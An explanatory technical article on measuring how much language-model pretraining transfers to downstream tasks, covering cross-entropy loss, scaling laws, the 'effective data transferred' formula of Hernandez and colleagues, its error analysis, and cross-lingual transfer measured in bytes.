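# Measuring how much pretraining transfers to specific downstream behaviours

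## What does it mean for pretraining to transfer?

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on one body of data has on how well a system later handles another. Today, this usually involves training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, in two rounds. During pretraining, developers train the network on a very large, mixed collection of text, images or other material, which produces a "base model". During fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Pretraining transfers to the later task if the network does better at it, or needs fewer examples to do equally well, than it would without pretraining.

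Developers rely on transfer all the time. Pretraining a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the expense makes sense because one base model can then serve many purposes. Measuring transfer is harder, because it requires a scale for performance and a second network, trained without the pretraining, for comparison. Most attempts have used language models and measured performance by the loss.

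### Loss, perplexity and the kind of text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. For example, the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by "blue" but not by "refrigerator". Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

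Cross-entropy loss measures how well this has worked. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred, takes its natural logarithm and flips the sign. The loss is the average of these values:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A token at one half adds 0.69 nats, and one at a hundredth adds 4.6. Lower is better.

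Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20.

The test text must be new to the model. If the training data includes test sentences, the model gives them too high a probability and the loss comes out too low, an error that Jurafsky and Martin call data contamination. Loss also depends on the kind of text tested. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, with its own mix of subjects, styles and languages. The target distribution is the kind of data on which we want to measure transfer, such as Python code or medical writing.

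A model can reach a fairly low loss on text from sources it wasn't trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on web pages linked from Reddit, then tested them without fine-tuning on books, Wikipedia and other web text. As the models grew, their loss on these other sources fell along with their loss on the training source, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. Improvement on one kind of text therefore carries over to similar kinds. However, the experiment doesn't show how much training on web pages helps a model predict books, because it didn't include a model trained only on books.

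### The floor and the power law

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is only partly predictable. After "Her name was", even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over many names. Its remaining loss is the irreducible loss, which equals the entropy of the text, the standard measure of its unpredictability. Any further loss from a real model is the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this split as an exact identity, in which cross-entropy loss equals entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when the two agree.

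A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as some resource grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. L∞ is the irreducible loss, x₀ sets the scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, they fitted 3.12 + (N/80)^(−0.24) nats per token, where N is the number of parameters. Increasing N a thousandfold, from 80,000 to 80 million, lowers the total loss in this formula only from 3.31 to 3.16, but it lowers the reducible part from 0.19 to under 0.04. Subtracting L∞ and plotting both axes on logarithmic scales turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α. The line holds over the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence*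 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such laws as local empirical models and warns against reading them as universal theorems.

Language is a harder case because nobody has observed the floor of its loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D tokens of training data, with no constant term, so doubling the data multiplies the loss by about 0.94. They saw no flattening, but noted that the loss must eventually level off because the entropy of language is greater than zero. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of that entropy. The estimates that now exist are extrapolations. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, projected from the losses of publicly released models. The lowest loss it reports under the same settings is 0.638, from Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base.

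### One network, with and without pretraining

Nearly every measure of transfer compares two networks of the same design and size on the same held-out test. One network, the from-scratch baseline, starts from random parameters and trains only on data from the target distribution. The other goes through pretraining first and then trains on the same target data.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, ran this comparison at OpenAI with Python code as the target. They pretrained one set of networks on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python from public GitHub repositories. They trained the baselines only on the Python. The networks being compared need to be the same size because Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger networks reach a given loss from fewer examples. Comparing a large pretrained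 network with a small baseline would therefore attribute the effect of size to pretraining.

On a plot of loss against the amount of Python, the curves for both networks fall. The baseline's curve starts very high, drops steeply and then levels off. The pretrained network's curve starts much lower and falls more gently, because the network has already learned part of what it needs during pretraining. The gap between the curves is widest when Python data is scarce and narrows as the amount grows.

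The made-up numbers in this table illustrate what one can learn from such a plot. Suppose the floor for Python is 1 nat per token and, for the baseline, every tenfold increase in data halves the loss above the floor.

| Python tokens used | Baseline loss | Pretrained loss | Loss saved | Tokens the baseline needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 100 million |
| 10 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | about 210 million |
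| 100 million | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | about 550 million |

The vertical reading is how much pretraining lowers the loss for a fixed amount of data, which is 3.0 nats at 1 million tokens. The horizontal reading is how much data pretraining saves at a fixed loss. The pretrained network reached a loss of 2.0 with 1 million tokens of Python, and the baseline needs 100 million to reach the same loss, so pretraining saved 99 million tokens. Hernandez and colleagues call this quantity the effective data transferred.

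These readings can move in opposite directions. Going down the table, the loss saved shrinks from 3.0 nats to 0.4, while the tokens saved grow from 99 million to about 450 million. This happens because the baseline's curve is nearly flat by then, so even a small further cut in loss takes a lot of data. The ratio of the baseline's tokens to the tokens actually used falls, from 100 to 5.5. A claim that pretraining "helps less" as target data grows is therefore incomplete unless it includes the unit.

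There are good reasons to prefer the horizontal reading. People can put a price on a million tokens of medical text, whereas a nat has no obvious value, and many tasks lack a dataset large enough to train a big network from scratch. The horizontal reading is also less sensitive to tokenization. Kaplan and colleagues expect a change in tokenization to rescale the loss by an overall factor. Rescaling both curves by the same factor changes the vertical gap between them but not the horizontal distance, provided that the data is counted in a unit such as characters rather than tokens.

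The measure also has drawbacks. It requires the baseline's whole curve, which takes many training runs, and it gives no value if the baseline never reaches the pretrained network's loss. It also counts only target data, leaving out the 24 billion characters of English and the computation spent on them. Hernandez and colleagues defend leaving out the computation spent on pretraining when a pretrained model already exists, as it does for most people who fine-tune one. The omission would be serious for a developer deciding whether to pretrain at all.

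### Three meanings of "downstream behaviour"

"Downstream" covers whatever a model does after pretraining, and loss on Python measures only one part of this. A company that fine-tunes a model for programming mostly wants to know whether the model's programs run. A safety researcher may want to know whether the model will write malware when asked. These questions require different measurements.

Loss on a kind of text is an average over tokens. A capability is what a model can do when someone trains or prompts it to try. Researchers usually measure it with a score on a task, such as the share of programs that pass their tests. A propensity is what a model tends to do by default, such as refuse, flatter, take risks or deceive.

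Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that success is likely only inside a band. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

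They then steered models from six families towards either extreme on four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Propensity and capability together predicted the models' success better than either did alone, which is decent evidence that the two are distinct. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure resort to dangerous tools, similarly found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity.

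A measure built for loss may not carry over to capability, because a task score can depend on very few tokens. A 500-token program with one comparison sign reversed may fail every test, though its average loss is almost unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin hold that only a test in the application itself can show whether a better language model helps with the task. Still, when Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify photographs, the classification loss followed a smooth power law in model size. It kept improving even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost reached its lower limit, so judging by the generative loss alone, one would have expected the gains to stop. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that simple equations are easier to find for loss than for task accuracy. They tested only Python, and only networks that learn to predict the text itself. They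 leave open whether their findings extend to training on labelled examples or to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to shape many of the tendencies that matter for safety.

The horizontal reading is hard to apply to propensities. It needs a curve that only falls, so that each loss corresponds to one amount of data. Neither a higher nor a lower refusal rate counts as better, and the rate may rise during training and then drop, so that one rate matches several amounts of data. The from-scratch baseline is also a problem, because a network trained only on a few thousand examples of refusal can barely form a sentence. One could still ask how many more examples it would need before it refused as a pretrained model does, but the answer would probably reflect the data needed to learn English far more than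 the data needed to learn to refuse.

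## How much target data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula to the effective data transferred. The formula uses the size of a network and the amount of Python used to fine-tune it to estimate how much additional Python the pretraining was worth. It fits their measurements well over a wide range, but they have much less evidence for their interpretation of its constants.

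### The experiment

They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, under three curricula. The baselines trained on Python from scratch, a second set pretrained on English text first, and a third pretrained on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages. The non-Python code came to 240 billion characters, about two-thirds of it in C, Java, JavaScript and C++. The Python dataset held 22 billion characters, and they kept back 3% of it for testing.

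They varied both the number of parameters and the amount of Python by a factor of about 10,000. They trained each network to its optimal early-stopping point, where its loss on unseen code was lowest. This matters most when data is scarce, because a large network can run through a small dataset many times and start to memorise it, after which its loss on new code rises. Stopping at the lowest point gets the most out of each dataset, so the comparison is between amounts of data rather than lengths of training.

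Hernandez and colleagues matched the training settings less carefully to the task. They took the settings from earlier work on training from scratch on English, and tried other learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) only for some larger models on small datasets, without finding an improvement. Training on small datasets also ended before the learning rate had reached its intended level. The rate climbed over the first 3,000 steps, and each step used 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so reaching the intended level would have taken more than 15,000 passes through the smallest dataset, which had 100,000 tokens. If the low learning rate held the fine-tuned networks back, the experiment understates how much they gained from pretraining when they had very little Python.

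With a fixed amount of Python data, networks trained from scratch improved with size only up to a point, beyond which the lack of data limited their performance. Pretrained networks fine-tuned on the same data kept improving with size, though more slowly than they would have with plenty of data.

Not counting the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning also took less computation than training from scratch when both used 300 million characters of Python. The pretrained networks reached a lower loss for the same computation, and the gap was larger for larger networks. With 10 billion characters, the best loss for a given amount of computation was about the same with or without pretraining. But fine-tuned networks stayed close to the best loss for the computation used during most of their training, while networks trained from scratch reached it only briefly.

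### Effective data and the fitted law

The formula needs symbols for three amounts of Python, all in characters. D_F is the fine-tuning data, D_E is the total effective data, which the from-scratch baseline needs to match the fine-tuned network's loss, and D_T is the effective data transferred:

D_T = D_E − D_F

Researchers still measure effective data, sometimes without the rest of the 2021 analysis. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), for example, converts losses into effective data by inverting a scaling law fitted to a reference training method.

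Hernandez and colleagues found that a product of two powers described D_T well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

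The fit covers only the low-data regime, where the amount of Python used for fine-tuning is at most a tenth of what a network of that size is estimated to need to reach 99% of its performance with unlimited Python. The formula holds over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data within this regime, but breaks down outside it.

Consider a network with 40 million parameters, pretrained on English and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, perhaps 10,000 lines of code. The steps are:

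D_F^α = (3 × 10⁵)^0.18 ≈ 9.68

N^β = (4 × 10⁷)^0.38 ≈ 774

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸

By this calculation, pretraining on English was worth about 140 million characters of Python, or about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues use the same network as the labelled example on their plot of measured losses, where they estimate the effective data transferred at about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, or 300 million characters.

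The law and the plot thus differ by a factor of about two. Rounding in the printed constants could shift the calculated value by a fifth at most, so most of the gap must come from the fit or from the approximate reading of the plot. The law uses only three constants to summarise networks of very different sizes, and a miss by a factor of two is hard to see on logarithmic axes that span several powers of ten. It also corresponds to a small difference in loss, since doubling the data lowers the loss by only about 6% in the law Kaplan and colleagues fitted for English. The transfer law is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude of transfer, but it is not a substitute for measuring the value for a particular network.

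### Why the multiplier falls

Dividing total effective data by fine-tuning data gives the effective data multiplier, the factor by which pretraining stretches the data at hand:

D_E / D_F = (D_F + D_T) / D_F = 1 + k · N^β / D_F^(1−α)

In the low-data regime, D_T is far larger than D_F, so the 1 in the multiplier has little effect. Because α is less than 1, D_F has a positive exponent in the denominator, and the multiplier falls as fine-tuning data grows. For networks pretrained on English, ten times as much Python fine-tuning data raises D_T by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F shrinks by a factor of about 6.6.

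The fitted law gives these values for the network with 40 million parameters:

| Fine-tuning data (characters) | D_T after English | Multiplier | D_T after English and code | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,820 |
| 3 million | 216 million | 73 | 681 million | 228 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 | 849 million | 29 |

The last row assumes that 30 million characters still counts as scarce data for a network of this size.

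A simple case helps explain the pattern. Suppose the pretraining data had been P characters of Python from the same source as the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on D_F more, the network would have seen P + D_F characters, so D_T would equal P whatever the size of D_F. The multiplier would be 1 + P/D_F, which is very large when D_F is small and approaches 1 as D_F grows. Pretraining on English behaves somewhat like this, because the useful knowledge it supplies grows only slightly as the network sees more Python.

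A falling multiplier is still an empirical finding, and a different scaling law gives a different answer. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted the loss of a fine-tuned model as

L = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the irreducible loss. The term G, the transfer gap, limits how far even unlimited pretraining can lower the loss, and A, a and b are fitted constants. In Barnett's convention p equals 1 for a model with no pretraining. Setting the loss of a model fine-tuned on f₁ equal to that of an unpretrained model trained on f₂ gives

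f₂ = f₁ · [(A + G) / (A · p^(−a) + G)]^(1/b)

The bracket doesn't contain f₁, so the multiplier f₂/f₁ is the same whether fine-tuning data is scarce or plentiful. (The version Barnett prints has a slip in the fraction, but f₂ is proportional to f₁ there too.) The two laws can't both be right over the same range. The 2021 evidence on this question is more direct, because Hernandez and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch. Barnett fitted the losses of one model, fine-tuned from 15 points along its pretraining, and did not set out to measure effective data.

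### Ten times the model or a hundred times the data

For networks pretrained on English, β is roughly twice α. Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, while using a hundred times more fine-tuning data multiplies it by 100^0.18, or about 2.3. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a tenfold increase in model size raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data.

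This exchange rate is high because additional fine-tuning data increases D_T so little, and it rises as α falls. With the constants for English and code, the same calculation makes a tenfold larger model worth about 9,000 times more fine-tuning data. The rate applies only to D_T. Each network's D_T is measured against a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines reach a lower loss from the same data, so a small network and a large one with equal D_T will usually have different losses.

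Hernandez and colleagues propose a practical way to decide whether to collect more data when data is expensive, as with human judgements of what makes a good summary. They suggest fine-tuning a model on 1% and on 10% of the existing dataset, then varying the model size on the full dataset. The results would show how much a shortage of data reduces performance, expressed as an equivalent reduction in model size. They suspected that measurements needing even fewer resources might be possible, for instance from examples placed in a model's prompt, but did not try them.

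To connect D_T with the loss itself, they turned to the law that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted for networks trained from scratch on English:

L ≈ [ (N_C / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C / D ]^(α_D)

D is the amount of training data, and N_C, D_C, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. As N grows with D held fixed, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss settles at (D_C / D)^(α_D). This is the point at which a from-scratch network stops benefiting from size. For a pretrained network, Hernandez and colleagues replaced D with the effective data transferred:

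L ≈ [ (N_C / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C / (k · D_F^α · N^β) ]^(α_D)

Now N appears in the denominator of the second term too, so a larger network has more effective data with the same fine-tuning dataset. With Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.095 for α_D, a tenfold increase in size would lower a data-limited loss by about 8%. That matches the general pattern in the experiment, where pretrained networks kept improving with size after the baselines had stopped.

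Hernandez and colleagues present the combined equation only as a possibility because they could not get its from-scratch part to fit their Python baselines well, which they attribute to insufficient tuning. For the same reason, they defined transfer relative to a baseline and not through a formula for the fine-tuned loss. They also offer a speculative picture of pretraining, in which all possible Python is a surface and learning covers it with examples. English covers part of this surface, but more sparsely than Python would.

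### What k, α and β measure

A larger k means pretraining transfers more readily when fine-tuning data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues propose α as a measure of how close the pretraining distribution is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. Closeness depends on direction, so pretraining on English may help a network learn Python more than the reverse. They suggest that β depends only on the network's architecture and the target distribution, and reflects how well the architecture generalises on the target.

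The value of k depends on the unit of data, since counting tokens instead of characters would change k but not the exponents. It also has to be interpreted together with α. Adding other code to the pretraining data multiplied k by 11, but D_T is 11 times larger only at a single character of fine-tuning data. At 300,000 characters, it is 3.8 times larger. The advantage shrinks as fine-tuning data grows, although the two fitted lines would not cross until about 2.6 trillion characters, over a hundred times the size of the whole Python dataset.

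A good argument supports the proposed reading of α. When the pretraining data comes from the target distribution itself, D_T is constant and α is zero, so the most closely related source possible has the smallest exponent. The measured values are also in the expected order, with 0.096 for the mix that includes code and 0.18 for English alone.

But that compares only two numbers, which would have come out in the expected order half the time by chance, and Hernandez and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The pretraining datasets also differed in size, not only in similarity to Python. The non-Python code alone was ten times the size of the English dataset. As Barnett points out, the 2021 study did not explore how transfer depends on the amount of pretraining data, and the formula has no term for it, so any such effect would show up in k or α. The unfinished warm-up of the learning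 rate could have affected α too. If it reduced D_T mainly for the smallest datasets, D_T would appear to rise more steeply with D_F than it really does.

Even with perfect measurements, a small α would not establish that two distributions are close. If the pretraining data were almost all random characters with a little Python mixed in, the random characters would teach the network nothing about code, and the Python would provide a small, fixed amount of transfer. D_T would be low but constant, so α would be zero, the same value as for pretraining on pure Python. Only k would distinguish the two cases, because α describes at most how transfer changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, not how much transfer there is. Hernandez and colleagues ran a control for stray Python in their English text and concluded that most of the transfer they measured came from the English.

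Results from electrocardiogram models cast further doubt on α as a general measure of closeness. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to transformers that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models were pretrained to recognise six heart conditions and fine-tuned on six other tasks. The exponent on D_F was 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 for three tasks with diagnostic standards similar to those of the pretraining data, but 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, which is further from the pretraining task. Li and colleagues therefore treat a larger exponent as a sign of better transfer, the opposite of the 2021 reading. An exponent above 1 also means that the multiplier rises as fine-tuning data grows.

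This result doesn't conclusively refute Hernandez and colleagues. The heart networks learned from labelled examples, and Hernandez and colleagues did not claim that their results would extend to that setting. Li and colleagues also fitted the exponents to points sampled from smoothed curves. Still, the result shows that a small α on a new pair of distributions isn't enough to conclude that they are close.

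A convincing test would need many sources and many targets. *ATLAS* (2025), a Google Research study of multilingual language models, gives an idea of the scale, with transfer scores for 1,444 language pairs. The scores measure how much training on one language helps or hurts another, and do not come from the 2021 formula. Many of the results fit the idea that closer languages transfer better. According to the summary in *ATLAS*, Norwegian gains mainly from Swedish and German, and Arabic from Hebrew. But English, French and Spanish help the widest range of languages, which Google Research thinks is likely due to the quality, variety and quantity of their web text. A source can therefore transfer well for reasons other than its similarity to the target, and a single exponent would not separate these reasons.

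Exponents from different studies may not refer to the same quantity. Li, Liu and Xing used effective data transferred to choose how much instruction-following, mathematics and code data to include in a fine-tuning dataset (*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2025). Their formula, k · D^α, resembles the one from Hernandez and colleagues (2021), but D is the amount of data from the other domains. Their α therefore describes how transfer grows with the source data rather than with the target data, as it does in Hernandez and colleagues' formula.

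β was 0.38 with both pretraining mixes. This supports the claim that β does not depend on the source, at least for two sources that were both half English or more. The claim that β depends on the architecture and the target is untested, because every network was a transformer and every target was Python. With the electrocardiogram networks, the exponent on model size was negative for all six tasks, so larger models transferred less. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which allows β to differ between targets, but the benefit of size seen with Python, including the exchange rate between model size and data, may not hold elsewhere.

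### From fine-tuning to a few examples

Hernandez and colleagues also used the law to ask why large language models can do tasks from only a few examples. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, often performs better when its prompt includes worked examples, even though its parameters do not change. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and they use the term zero-shot when the prompt has no examples.

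The law doesn't work directly for the zero-shot case, because D_F = 0 makes D_T zero, which would mean pretraining is worthless without fine-tuning. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" therefore uses one character as a stand-in for zero. At D_F = 1 the formula reduces to k · N^β, which is about 3.7 × 10⁸ characters for a model the size of GPT-3 pretrained on English. Without any fine-tuning on Python, such a model should predict Python about as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 370 million characters of it.

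Increasing the fine-tuning data from one character to 300 characters, about a few lines of code, multiplies the effective data by 300^0.18, or 2.8. This brings the total to about 1 billion characters, so each of the 300 is worth, on average, more than 2 million characters of training from scratch. Given this result, Hernandez and colleagues were not surprised that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher with examples than without on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

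For a model pretrained on English and code, the zero-shot estimate is 4.1 × 10⁹ characters, and with 300 characters of Python it is only 1.7 times as large. Adding other programming languages to pretraining thus raises the effective data 11-fold near zero-shot, but less than 7-fold at 300 characters. The researchers had expected more than a tenfold gain in the few-shot case. The 4.1 billion characters are less than 2% of the 240 billion characters of other code available for pretraining. The researchers took the modest gain as a sign that training on Python itself is far better than training on other programming languages, and they recommended using data from the target distribution where possible.

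"Scaling Laws for Transfer" calls the whole analysis relatively speculative, and it extrapolates far beyond the measurements. GPT-3 is about a hundred times larger than the largest network in the experiment, and one character is about 100,000 times less than the smallest fine-tuning dataset. Over such a range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimates. If β were really 0.33 instead of 0.38, and k were adjusted so that the law still gave the same D_T for a network of 1 billion parameters, the estimate for GPT-3 would fall by more than a fifth. An error of 0.05 in α, with D_T held fixed at 300,000 characters, would change the estimate at one character by a factor of almost two.

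The comparison with few-shot learning also assumes that reading 300 characters in a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning on them. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, and the experiment did not test learning from prompts. The SuperGLUE scores can't substitute for such a test, because they measure accuracy on questions about English, while the law concerns loss on Python.

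## How is that amount estimated, and how large is the error?

When we use the from-scratch baseline's curve to convert a loss into an amount of data, a tiny error in the loss can cause a very large error in the estimated amount.

### From a loss to an amount of data

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train networks of one size from scratch on several amounts of target data, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens of Python, and record each network's loss on held-out Python. These points trace the baseline's curve.
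2. Pretrain a network of the same size, fine-tune it on an amount D_F of target data, and record its loss on the same held-out data.
3. Find the amount of data at which the baseline's curve reaches this loss. This amount is D_E.
4. Subtract D_F from D_E to get D_T.

Step 3 usually requires a value between two measured points, and there are several ways to estimate it. The made-up baseline used earlier had a loss of 3.0 with 10 million tokens and 2.0 with 100 million. Suppose a fine-tuned network reaches a loss of 2.5.

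| Method | Estimated D_E |
|---|---|
| Straight line between the two points | 55 million tokens |
| Straight line, using the logarithm of the data | 32 million |
| Straight line, using the logarithms of data and loss | 28 million |
| Inverting the formula behind the made-up points | 26 million |

The plain straight line gives more than twice the correct value because a baseline's loss curve flattens as data grows. A line joining two points on the curve therefore lies above it and reaches any given loss at a larger dataset size. For this baseline, the overestimate can reach a factor of 2.2 when each dataset is ten times the size of the previous one, but it stays below 8% when each is twice the size. Taking logarithms removes most of the error because it makes the curve straighter.

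The last method works on real data only if a scaling law fits the baseline well. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* takes this approach, fitting L = a·D^b + c, with b negative, to runs with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens. These runs are not from-scratch baselines, because each one mixes the target data into a much larger amount of web text. The paper therefore reports only the ratio between the effective data of two training methods:

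D₂ / D₁ = ((L₂ − c) / (L₁ − c))^(1/b)

The constant a cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio depends less on the reference runs. The exponent b and the floor c remain, so an error in either still changes the ratio.

Fitting a law smooths out the noise in individual runs that interpolation would carry into the estimate, but a law with the wrong shape makes estimates wrong across the whole range. Hernandez and colleagues interpolated between their Python baselines because they found no law that fitted them well enough.

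### How a small error in loss grows

Suppose the from-scratch loss follows

L = E + B · D^(−b)

where E is the loss that a network of this size would reach with unlimited target data, and B and b are fitted constants. The slope of the curve is

dL/dD = −b · B · D^(−b−1) = −b · (L − E) / D

Rearranging gives the relative error in D that results from a small error ΔL in the loss:

ΔD / D ≈ ΔL / (b · (L − E))

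The excess loss, L − E, shrinks as data grows, so the same error in the loss has a larger effect on estimates further along the curve. The table uses b = 0.3 and an error of 0.01 nats, which changes perplexity by only 1%.

| Excess loss (nats) | Approximate error in D_E | Estimate as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.94 to 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.73 to 1.42 |
| 0.02 | 170% | 0.26 to 10 |

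The last column comes from the full formula, with the loss 0.01 nats too high or too low. At an excess loss of 0.02, the approximation breaks down because an error of 0.01 is half of the excess. The estimate could then be as low as a quarter of the true value or as high as ten times the true value.

Subtracting D_F from D_E to get D_T can increase the relative error. If D_E is 100 times D_F, the relative error in D_T is almost the same as in D_E. But if D_E is only 1.2 times D_F, a 7% error in D_E becomes a 42% error in D_T.

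This helps explain why the 2021 power law breaks down outside the low-data regime. Hernandez and colleagues note that their baselines' curves nearly overlap when data is plentiful, so a small variation in performance could change the estimate greatly. They also suspect that tuning matters more there. Their plot of this regime omits every point with a D_T of zero or less, so any noise makes the remaining points too high on average.

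The problem can arise even at the edge of the low-data regime, which is a tenth of the data needed for 99% of full performance. If b is 0.3, the excess loss at that point is double what it is with the full amount, about 2% of the total instead of about 1%. For a network with a loss of 1 nat, the excess is about 0.02 nats, which is the worst case in the table.

The low-data regime is defined by a limit on D_F, but the error depends on D_E, which can be far along the baseline's curve even when a network is fine-tuned on very little data. Some estimates within the regime may therefore be fragile too. The 2021 law fits well in this regime, which suggests that the losses were less noisy than in this example or that b was larger for Python. The regime's boundary is also uncertain. Hernandez and colleagues placed it where networks trained on part of the data reached a set percentage of the performance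 of those trained on all of it. They required 99% for baselines but 95% for fine-tuned networks, a difference they describe as a judgement call.

They then fitted the law in two stages. First, they plotted the fraction D_T/D_E against model size for each amount of fine-tuning data and saw that a single exponent, 0.38, suited all the curves. Then they fitted how the remaining constant changed with D_F. This second fit weighted every dataset size equally, although the error formula implies that estimates from the flat part of a baseline's curve should get less weight.

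Averaging over many runs reduces random error, but not the bias from a badly tuned baseline. For example, if poor settings raise the baseline's loss by 0.05 nats at every dataset size and b is 0.3, the estimate of D_E is 42% too high when the fine-tuned network has an excess loss of 0.5, and ten times too high when it has an excess loss of 0.1. Poor fine-tuning settings lower D_E, making pretraining look less useful than it is.

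### Transfer between languages, in bytes

De Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to human languages in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*. They pretrained transformers with about 65 million parameters, each on about 6 billion bytes of web text in English, Russian or Chinese. They then fine-tuned them on other languages from a set of ten targets, using between 6 million and 6 billion bytes of text.

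The networks read and predicted text one byte at a time. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and it has 256 possible values. Most language models instead use a tokenizer to split text into tokens. A tokenizer built for English may break Korean into many small fragments, some of which hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. Using bytes avoids this problem and gives D_T in bytes.

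The main results are for networks fine-tuned on 6 million bytes. The baselines had per-byte perplexities between 6.3 and 16.3, and the pretrained networks had between 2.4 and 4.5. The table gives D_T in megabytes (MB).

| Target language | From English | From Russian | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 101.0 | 99.0 | 90.6 |
| German | 95.3 | 47.9 | 31.8 |
| English | – | 174.6 | 67.0 |
| Spanish | 121.1 | 67.9 | 50.3 |
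| Finnish | 76.6 | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| Indonesian | 102.6 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| Japanese | 47.5 | 47.8 | 69.5 |
| Korean | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Russian | 75.6 | – | 48.5 |
| Chinese | 29.2 | 26.2 | – |

De Souza and colleagues describe most values as lying between 50 and 100 MB. Strictly, 12 of the 27 do, and another eight fall just short of 50. For many targets, one source language stands out while the other two give similar values, even when both are distant from the target. Finnish gains 77 MB from English, 51 from Russian and 50 from Chinese. (The paper's text gives different Finnish values, two of which belong to Indonesian in its own table.)

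They argue that D_T would be close to zero if pretraining taught mainly the features of one language. They conclude that the networks also learn something common to many languages, such as facts about the world or general patterns in text.

The amount also depends on the direction of transfer. Pretraining on Russian was worth 175 MB of English text, while pretraining on English was worth only 76 MB of Russian text. This is weak evidence for the 2021 suggestion that closeness between distributions depends on direction, because the content of the web text also differs between languages. De Souza and colleagues warn against comparing results across target languages for this reason.

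### Contamination and language distance

The apparent common knowledge might come from contamination, such as Finnish in the "Russian" pretraining text. De Souza and colleagues used a language detector to count lines of the target language in the pretraining data and lines of the source language in the target data. They then calculated each count's rank correlation with D_T, leaving out the largest fine-tuning dataset. The correlations were 0.19 for source contamination and 0.27 for target contamination, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Because both are weak, they concluded that contamination does not explain the transfer.

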